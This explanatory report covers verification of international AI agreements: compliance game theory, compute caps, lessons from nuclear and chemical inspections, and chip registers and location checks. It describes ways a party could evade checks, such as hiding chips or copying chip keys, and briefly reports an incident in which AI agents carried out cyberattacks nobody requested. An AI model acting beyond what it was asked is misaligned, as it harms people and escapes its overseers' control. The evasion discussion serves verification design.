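# Verifying international agreements on AI, and using AI to monitor AI development

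## What would an AI agreement need to verify, and why is trust not enough?

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Arms-control treaties have long relied on it. Under an AI agreement, one state would check that another is keeping a promise to limit, slow or test the AI systems built on its territory. The state or body that checks is the verifier, and the state or company being checked is the inspected party. Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. These systems carry the risks that might persuade rival states to negotiate, such as help with biological and cyber attacks or a loss of human control. Building them also takes industrial amounts of equipment, which inspectors can examine. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025)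 found only a handful of papers on the subject from 2023 to 2025, whereas verification in nuclear arms control has been refined over decades.

### Why a willing state might still refuse

Two states, A and B, can each keep to a limit on AI development or carry on as before. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps the limit | B carries on |
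|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A carries on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose states A and B each value a shared limit on AI development at 3 and an open race at 1. A still gains one point by exceeding the limit, whatever B does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not. The same is true for B, so if neither can see what the other is doing, both exceed the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A state that foresees this outcome may reject a limit that it would sincerely have kept.

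The 4 reflects the point in Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the developer keeps most of the gains from more capable AI, while the catastrophic risks fall on everybody. The 0 is what a state gets if it holds back alone. It has weakened its own AI industry, as Baker and colleagues note, and it still faces the hazards of everyone else's systems.

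Verification lowers the expected payoff of cheating. Suppose the verifier catches cheating with probability p, early enough that the other state resumes development and both end up with 1. Cheating then yields 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p, on average, which falls below the 3 for honesty once p exceeds one third. That threshold is low because a secret lead is worth only 4. If a government believes the lead would be worth 20, p must exceed 17/19, or about 89 percent. How strict verification must be therefore depends heavily on the value of a secret lead, which nobody knows. Scher and Thiergart plan for a high value. They assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on a forbidden project and possibly billions more on defeating the checks, and they want verification and enforcement together to multiply the cost of cheating by about a hundred.

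*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues, contrary to the table, that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both powers. Lowering the 4 to a 2, on the ground that a state racing alone also endangers itself, would support this view. The best reply to a rival that keeps the limit would then be to keep it too. But each state would still need some confidence in the other. If A thinks that B will comply with probability q, A's expected payoff is 3q from restraint and 1 + q from carrying on, so A should hold back only if q is above one half. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) likewise holds that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained. The states therefore still need verification in this version of the game, though it serves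 more to reassure them than to deter them.

The 0 is also open to dispute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States alone would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. Scher and Thiergart accept that the United States might manage without an agreement for a while, if export controls on chips and very strong security around its models preserved its lead. Both arguments make one-sided restraint less of a disadvantage, but neither makes it safe for long, and Lifland and colleagues themselves treat domestic rules as a start that international coordination should follow.

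### Chips, data centres and compute

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and a file is easy to hide. Electricity use is harder to hide, but electricity has many other uses. Chips are specialised and too bulky to hide as easily as a file, which is why Baker and colleagues base their scheme on accounting for chip use.

AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic that AI requires, such as NVIDIA's H100 and Google's TPU. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which house, power and cool computer systems. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, but Scher and Thiergart expect only a small fraction to contain AI chips. They estimate that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips.

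The chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training makes or improves a model by processing large quantities of data and adjusting the model's weights. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question or to let an AI agent write software. A single training or inference job is called a workload. Compute is the processing the chips do, which engineers measure in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in chip-hours and chip-days.

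Suppose an agreement forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a typical chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they average 40 percent of that speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In a day (86,400 seconds), one chip then does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a run at the limit needs about 2.9 million chip-days. Assume also that each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts.

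| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 1.4 megawatts |

The total electricity is about 97 gigawatt-hours in every row, so a cheat can choose only how quickly to use it. The 10,000-chip site draws a tenth of the power, which makes it harder to notice from outside, but the verifier has ten times as long to find it. At 1,000 chips, the run takes so long that it would hardly be worth starting. Baker and colleagues set a similar threshold, defining "large-scale" computing as the use of thousands of high-end chips over multiple months. They leave smaller uses largely alone, partly because checking them would mean intruding on ordinary businesses and even consumer hardware. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites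 of around 5,000 chips carry out one large run together.

### What states might promise

An inspector cannot check a promise of "safe AI". *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, therefore examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that another party can check.

The simplest such claim is that a party has stayed under a cap on training compute. To check it, the verifier needs to know how many AI chips the party has, where they are and how they have been used. Scher and Thiergart would first locate the chips, then rule out sites that could not support a large training run, then examine the rest. At each remaining site, the operator keeps a register of workloads and the verifier tests it, for example by rerunning some of the work. Finally, the operator must show that the unexplained chip time is too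 little for a violation. In the example above, the total across all sites must be below 2.9 million chip-days, so the verifier can tolerate some gaps in the record. The cap itself is a flawed rule, however, because training compute is only a proxy for danger and is becoming a weaker one.

Verifying a pause requires evidence that something did not happen. Baker and colleagues describe a halt in terms of the traces that a breach would leave. Further development would produce a new, better-performing model with a suspect training history, and further deployment would produce new outputs from a model that the rules had withdrawn from use. If the agreement lets existing AI services continue, the chips keep running inference, and the verifier has to distinguish inference from training on the same machines. An agreement to switch the chips off altogether would be easier to verify, but it would be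 far harder to get countries to sign it.

If an agreement requires safety tests, the verifier needs evidence about a particular model. A state might promise to test whether each frontier model helps people seeking weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. The verifier must then establish that the tested model is the one in use, that neither side tampered with the test, and that the test measures what it is supposed to. The last is a scientific problem, and Scher and Thiergart regard the science of AI evaluation as still immature. Querying the public version of a model over the internet is not enough. Baker and colleagues observe that such queries miss systems used only in private, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the verifier's questions and arrange good answers.

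A limit on AI-run AI research, in which AI systems design and carry out the work that produces better AI systems, is probably the hardest of these promises to verify. The same chips can run the same experiments whether people or AI agents direct them, so counting chip-hours does little to show which is happening. A scheme that monitors only large-scale compute could also miss much of the work, which may consist of small experiments. Verifiers would need evidence from inside the company, including records of what its AI agents did, who approved the work and how research staff spend their time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who work on site beside laboratory and data-centre employees, question them about their work and examine the hardware by hand. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China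 to prepare verification measures for the risks of automated research.

Baker and colleagues list other possible promises, such as public disclosure, shared access to leading models and limits on military AI. Much of the checking would be the same for all of them, because the verifier must first identify which models, data and code the inspected party used and can then run whatever test the rule requires. They caution that a model might still be dangerous even if a verifier confirms beyond doubt that training it took fewer than a certain number of operations.

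### Declared and undeclared computing

Most schemes begin with the inspected party declaring its own chips and workloads. Baker and colleagues therefore divide the verifier's job into two tasks: checking that declared uses are as described and within the rules, and checking that nothing is undeclared.

A developer can hide a violation in the computing it declares. It can lie about a workload, for example by reporting a training run as inference. It can also describe a forbidden workload truthfully and hope that the verifier overlooks the violation, for example by declaring training data that contains prohibited biological sequences. An operator can also leave computing undeclared, either by running secret jobs on chips that the verifier knows about or by keeping chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

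If the operator of the site with 100,000 chips accounts for 90 percent of the chip time and conceals the rest, the hidden time is equivalent to 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in 289 days without any unregistered chips. A secret data centre with 10,000 chips could do the same. A violator could also combine 5,000 chips' worth of time from each source, and then neither check alone would find more than half of the violation. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer against this, for example setting the threshold for each check at half the overall one.

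A rational cheater will cheat where the checks are weakest. If the verifier has a 99 percent chance of catching misuse at known sites but a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden one, the chance of catching such a cheater is close to 20 percent. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguishes the correctness of a state's declaration from its completeness, and it strengthened its work on completeness in the 1990s after the discovery of undeclared nuclear material and activities in states already under comprehensive safeguards.

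### Errors and timing

A verifier can raise a false alarm, finding a violation where none took place, or miss a real violation. With a given instrument, reducing one error increases the other, so a verifier that treats every odd power reading as suspicious will miss fewer violations but make more false accusations. If 100 honest sites were checked monthly, even a 1 percent chance of error per check would produce about twelve false alarms a year, which would be hard for rivals to tolerate. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend graduated responses to ambiguous evidence, from a request for clarification, to closer investigation, to a temporary pause of the site or a partial penalty. An inspected party's refusal to cooperate is easier to interpret, because the agreement can define refusal itself as a violation.

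Timely detection means finding a violation soon enough for the other parties to act before the violator gains from it. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's definition of conversion time, the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. This can be compared with the time inspectors need to notice that material is missing. For a cap on AI training, the corresponding period is the length of the training run. Inspectors who visited every three months would visit at least three times during a 289-day run on 10,000 chips. If each visit had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the run, they would catch it about 88 percent of the time. A 29-day run on 100,000 chips could start and finish between two visits. The trained model would then be a file that its owner could copy and move, so late detection may leave the other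 parties with little to do except retaliate or resume development themselves.

### The push for an agreement in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their reasoning, which closely followed the two-state table, was that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Another signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, had maintained in January that slowing down was impossible because autocracies would press ahead, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement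 de l'IA (texte intégral)*. Amodei (2026) changed course on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, citing AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators with employee-like access who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way. The third step is global coordination, in which democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned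 whether the industry should police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. By November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was calling for legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the runaway form of AI-run AI research. He still rejected a pause, and he described the third step as US coordination with China on AI safety with export controls kept in place.

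## What does the record of arms-control inspections show?

Governments have let foreign inspectors and instruments check their nuclear and chemical programmes for decades, and the best of these arrangements worked well. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification system of each type. Weaker predecessors did fail, mostly by missing undeclared facilities. The record may overstate how well the strong systems work, because some violations may have gone undetected and Baker identified only a few serious attempts to cheat against them.

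*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), distinguishes two traditions that writers on AI often treat as one. Safeguards are checks on civilian industry inside a state, meant to show that nobody is diverting material to weapons. Arms-control treaties let rival states check each other's weapons. An AI agreement would probably need elements of both, since data centres are mostly civilian and the main parties would be military rivals.

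### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each state declares its material, and the operator of each facility files an inventory giving the material's type, quantity, form and location (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors then measure the material and check that the accounts balance. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships out 60. It should hold 90, and if inspectors find 82, the operator has to explain the missing 8.

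Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. If the seal on a container is intact, they can conclude that nobody has opened it and needn't measure the contents again. They call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field.

The system's worst failure was Iraq, which came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, and 142 states had one in force by 2023. Looking for undeclared activity is still slow. According to the IAEA's statement for 2024, which Energy Jobline (2025) republished, for 61 states the agency could vouch only for the declared material because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

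Safeguards also depend on the host's continuing consent. Iran has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025. In the quarter before the IAEA board met in November 2026, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. By then the agency had been unable to keep track of Iran's highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) gives the stock as 440.9 kilograms, which could yield as many as ten bombs. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began first. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about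 Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

### START and the factory gates

The first US-Soviet agreements on long-range missiles relied on national technical means, a state's own ways of watching from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but easily lost track of mobile ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles, therefore added inspectors. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recounts how thirty Americans lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

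START, signed in 1991, extended monitoring at the gates to long-range missiles and added inspections of bases. Its successor, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles, bombers and launchers, with locations. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts covered its warheads. The inspectors then counted the covered objects and compared the total with the list. Only the two parties had access, and no international body took part.

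The count left out many weapons, because these treaties limited deployed weapons and stored warheads did not count as deployed. Either party could also end the inspections. Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty expired in 2026 without a replacement. The world now has no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals for the first time since the 1970s, according to *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* (Kroenig and Marine, 2026).

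### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Members declare their stocks and any industrial plants that make or use listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors, checks the destruction of the stocks and makes routine visits to declared plants, so ordinary chemical companies have been subject to international inspections for nearly thirty years.

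The convention also lets members demand challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site in another member state. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, puts the notice at 12 hours. But no member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to use such rights against a violator backed by a great power.

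Proof of a violation does not always lead to strict penalties. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it cannot impose stricter measures itself. Russia backed Syria in the UN Security Council and blocked such measures there.

### The test ban, and the dispute over three inspections or seven

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies mainly on sensors. Its network of 337 facilities around the world detects the vibrations, sounds and airborne particles that a nuclear explosion produces, and member states share the data. The treaty would also let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event, but only after it enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named countries. Eight had not ratified when Baker wrote in 2023, and Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. Because the treaty is not in force, inspectors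 have no right under it to visit a site, even if the network detects a suspicious explosion there.

An earlier attempt to ban all nuclear tests failed over on-site inspections. In the early 1960s, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted to inspect the sites of some of the doubtful events on Soviet soil, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev feared that the inspectors would spy. In a letter dated 28 December 1962, President Kennedy told him that the United States had cut its request from 12–20 inspections a year to 8–10. Kennedy also offered safeguards to prevent inspectors from spying on the way to a site. Khrushchev replied that he considered inspection unnecessary and would allow two or three a year only for the sake of an agreement.

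By April 1963 the West had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote in a joint letter, which the Department of State (1963) sent to Moscow, that the difference "should not be impossible to resolve". They suggested a quota covering several years. A newspaper report from that month, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, put the offer at about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Moscow wanted to fix the number first and work out the procedures later, while the West thought it could not fix the number until it knew how an inspection would work. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

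Suppose the Soviet Union has 40 unexplained tremors in a year, some of them secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit its site. Their chance of exposing at least one test is as follows.

| Secret tests among the 40 tremors | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 34% | 64% |
| 10 | 59% | 89% |

Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but the table doesn't show which number is good enough. A single secret test would probably go undetected under either quota, so the choice depends on how much a cheating party would gain from one such test, or from five.

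Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws the same lesson from the episode, arguing that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept. In his view, technical evidence narrows the range of choices, but politicians choose within it, and some use real uncertainty to block an agreement they dislike. One example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its practicality depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions that made cheating look easiest and insist that any remaining risk was too great.

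Daley expects the same argument over limits on AI training, about how large an undeclared run the verifier must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. The compute cap in the first section is also open to this argument, because an opponent could always describe a smaller or better-hidden run that the verifier would miss.

### Who inspects whom

*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, compares 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015. It uses a database of such agreements kept by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

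| | Mechanisms | States inspect each other | An institution inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | 61 | 58 (95%) | 3 (5%) |
| Multilateral agreements | 38 | 20 (53%) | 18 (47%) |

Chennery and colleagues divide the institutional share in multilateral agreements into 26 percent for bodies that the treaty itself created and 21 percent for existing outside bodies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report the two categories together, as 47.4 percent. The two analyses disagree, however, on the number of agreements, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues give as 33.

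These percentages count a minor notification check the same as a large inspection programme. They also describe rights on paper, not how often they are used. Institutions hold 9 of the 13 challenge mechanisms in the data, but the history of the chemical convention shows that such a right can go unused. The pattern is still informative. Two rivals can inspect each other directly, but a hundred members would need thousands of separate arrangements to do so, so members of larger treaties tend to share an inspectorate. Nearly 40 percent of agreements have neither arrangement and operate with no oversight at all, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026).

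*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) used the same database to score the intensity of verification out of 100. START scored highest, at 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, scored 18.82. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain the exceptions better than danger does. The superpowers accepted intrusive checks because they had equal reason to demand them and equal ability to carry them out.

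### Transparency and security

An inspection can reveal more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this side effect is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can try to arm in secret while another watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. The watcher detects a failed attempt with probability τ, while a successful one soon becomes obvious. *S* is what the two states together gain from the agreement compared with its collapse, and *G* is how much better off the cheat would be if newly armed than if caught and punished. Leaving out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, an agreement can hold if

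[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the most that a cheat can expect to lose by forfeiting the agreement, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of 0.1 for λ, 5 for *S*, 25 for *G* and zero for *k*, the watcher needs a detection probability of at least 44 percent. If satellites provide only 20 percent and inspectors would raise it to 60 percent, the agreement needs inspectors.

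But inspectors may also learn where the host is weak, which would help their own state in a war. If they learn enough, their state may prefer attacking to keeping the agreement, and a host that foresees this will keep the inspectors out. An agreement is possible only if some level of access reassures the inspecting state without endangering the host.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could see under construction, but never agreed to limit aircraft or armies. Those limits would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. In the years before the 2003 war, Iraq obstructed inspectors, who posed a risk to Saddam Hussein's own safety. The office that concealed weapons also ran his bodyguard, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying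 to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, although Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes.

The Iraqi case shows that even when refusing inspections counts as a violation, it may be poor evidence of what a state is hiding. Iran now says it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb its nuclear sites. Iran may fear an attack, be using the threat as a pretext, or both.

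The INF Treaty shows that better-designed inspections can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes that the Soviet Union was still producing a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American negotiators devised a sensor for the factory gate that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of the permitted ones. Soviet political leaders also came to believe that military objections to inspections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power.

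Daley draws two further warnings about AI from this. First, the evidence a verifier needs is mixed with secrets. Records of chip use could reveal how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. Second, better analysis increases the risk of exposing these secrets, because a rival can combine harmless-looking reports with satellite images and hiring data, or store the reports until it has stronger AI to analyse them.

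Daley fears that all three problems will make each other worse. A state worried about spying restricts access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and domestic critics use the doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which renew the worry about spying. He proposes designing monitoring so that the inspected state can confirm what the verifier collected and kept. The INF sensor is an encouraging precedent, although it only had to recognise a type of missile. Daley calls it conjecture whether anyone could do the same for frontier computing against a hostile state.

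### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI chips, like missiles and uranium, are physical objects that inspectors can count. Baker concluded in 2023 that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training could become no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had managed. This would require preparing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a limited early system that governments could expand. All the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

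Counting chips reveals less than counting uranium, however. A state that diverts uranium to a bomb leaves a gap in the accounts, but a company can use 100,000 chips for a forbidden training run and still have all of them afterwards. The chips can also switch from serving customers to training a model within minutes, so an inspector who sees permitted work in the morning knows little about what the chips are doing that afternoon.

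AI inspectors would also have less time. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within one month, which would be too late for the 29-day training run described earlier. Deleting a forbidden model is harder to verify than destroying a missile under the INF Treaty, because a developer that deletes the model in front of inspectors may have copied it the day before. Rules on AI would also become outdated sooner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

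They also regard AI as harder because it is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, whereas the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. That contrast does not fit the whole record, since nuclear inspectors have always dealt with material that can fuel either a power station or a bomb. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers a better comparison, based on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to inspect on both counts and biotechnology is hard, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI clusters in between. They are as visible as heavy industry, but one cluster may serve researchers, customers and intelligence agencies.

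The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, objects more broadly that it is a category error to count and cap a general-purpose technology as if it were a weapon. This is a fair criticism of treating chips like START's missiles. It is a weaker criticism of the safeguards model, which lets a state run a civilian nuclear industry of any size, provided that inspectors can check its uses.

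The nuclear powers also had a reason for restraint that AI rivals may lack. Some of their treaties depended on both sides accepting that neither could escape the other's missiles. A state that expects an AI lead to become a lasting monopoly has much less reason to accept equality, as Daley notes, and better inspections would not change that.

In a paper for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Krawec assessed how technically, institutionally and politically feasible 24 IAEA tools would be in AI governance, and how soon they could be introduced. She discussed three of them in detail.

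| IAEA tool | Possible AI version | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of model releases, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting by states | Extra disclosures by developers, such as compute use and outside audits | Medium |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

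The ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily someone could set up each tool, not how much it would reveal about a cheat. Independent researchers could build the database without anyone's permission, but it would tend to miss projects that their owners kept secret. The hardware inventory would be far more useful to a verifier, but Krawec rates it low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

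## How can chips be tracked and hidden data centres found?

A verifier with a complete chip inventory could learn of a secret data centre by noticing missing chips, before anyone had found the building, but Krawec rated such an inventory as hard to set up. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings. Only a few plants make the chips, whereas a hidden data centre could be almost anywhere, and distributed training could split the work among many small buildings.

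### From the factory to the scrapyard

An AI chip passes through several companies before it is used. One plant etches processors onto silicon wafers, another joins each processor to its memory, and a server maker installs the finished chips, often eight to a machine. A register could start when a chip passes its final tests, because no one can count working chips before then. The second plant would report each chip's model and serial number, and inspectors could compare the total with the wafers and memory it bought. If it bought memory for 110,000 chips but reported 100,000, it would have to explain the difference.

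A serial number printed on a case is easy to copy, but newer chips carry better proof of identity. Nvidia builds a secret number, called a private key, into each of its Blackwell chips during manufacture. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check which chip signed it. The register would list the public keys beside the serial numbers.

The seller and the buyer would each record the sale, and the chip would stay on the seller's account until the buyer confirmed receipt. Inspectors could seal crates in transit, as nuclear inspectors seal containers. At the data centre they would count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras, mainly to make sure no chip left unrecorded. MIRI's *Summary* of work by its researchers Scher and Thiergart estimates that inspections like these could begin almost immediately with current technology.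 The obstacle is getting the host to let inspectors in.

Inspectors can test a random sample of servers instead of opening every one. Suppose an operator declares 620,000 chips in 77,500 servers, but has replaced 1,250 of the servers with dummies and removed the 10,000 chips they should contain. Inspectors who test 200 servers at random have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one dummy. This assumes that the operator cannot predict which servers they will choose and that a dummy always fails the test. A dummy is more likely to fail if the test requires a signature from each chip. The operator could also move real chips between sites ahead of the inspectors, so the inspectors would have to seal servers they had already counted or visit several sites at once.

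Disposal is the easiest stage to abuse. Chips break, and companies replace working ones with faster models. If owners could remove chips from the register just by reporting them as scrap, a dishonest owner could hide as many working chips as it needed. Inspectors would have to watch the chips being destroyed or collect them, and second-hand buyers would have to register their purchases as the first buyers did.

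### A stock balance

In a hypothetical example, a country's factories have made a million chips since the register opened, and inspectors now compare the records with the chips they can find.

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 1,000,000 |
| Exported, with confirmation from the buyer | −300,000 |
| Scrapped, with proof of destruction | −40,000 |
| **Should remain in the country** | **660,000** |
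| Installed in data centres | 620,000 |
| Stored in warehouses | 30,000 |
| **Missing** | **10,000** |

The 10,000 missing chips are only 1 percent of production, but the risk depends on their number, not their share of the total. In the example from the first section, 10,000 chips could do 10²⁶ operations in 289 days. If another 10,000 go missing in each of the next two years, the 30,000 chips could finish the same run in 96 days. Clerical errors or theft may explain some of the missing chips, but the verifier cannot tell from the balance alone.

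By the same arithmetic, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so fewer than about 7,900 missing chips could not complete one within a year. In this example, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.2 percent of the chips the factories had made. It would also have to weight each chip by its speed, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones.

### Measuring distance with a clock

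A location check would let the verifier confirm much of the register remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 150*t* kilometres away. Light is about a third slower in optical fibre, so the realistic limit is about 100*t* kilometres.

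Suppose a chip is registered in Singapore and a server there receives its reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, but a slow connection within Singapore could cause the same delay, so the check cannot show whether the chip has left. A cheat can therefore make a chip seem farther away than it is but cannot make it seem nearer.

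Timing the replies to several servers narrows the area further. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* compares the accuracy of Nvidia's version with that of other internet location services. Nvidia's version can indicate which country a chip is in, which is enough for export controls that aim to keep chips out of certain countries. It is less useful for an agreement between the United States and China, because most Chinese chips would legitimately be in China and the verifier would need to know whether they were in the declared building. A server next door could be used to check this if it received a reply within 0.2 milliseconds, which would put the chip within 30 kilometres. But each millisecond the chip spent signing its reply would add 150 kilometres to that limit. The verifier would also need a trusted server near every site, and a host that allowed this might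 also allow an ordinary inspection.

The check also depends on the private key staying secret. If a cheat copied the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign for a chip in Shenzhen. Nvidia's design never exposes the key to software, which protects it against most hackers. But a government laboratory could attack the chip physically, and MIRI warns that current protections are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key. The verifier's concern is a method that copies keys cheaply and leaves the chips working, since a cheat that destroyed a chip to get its key would have no chip left to hide.

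A cheat could also disconnect a chip. The verifier would then have to treat any silent chip as possibly missing, although honest operators switch chips off for repairs. If 1 percent of the 650,000 chips in the stock balance were offline on an average day, 6,500 would be silent, not far below the tolerance of 7,900. The agreement would need a deadline for operators to bring a silent chip back online or show it to an inspector.

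### What smuggling has revealed

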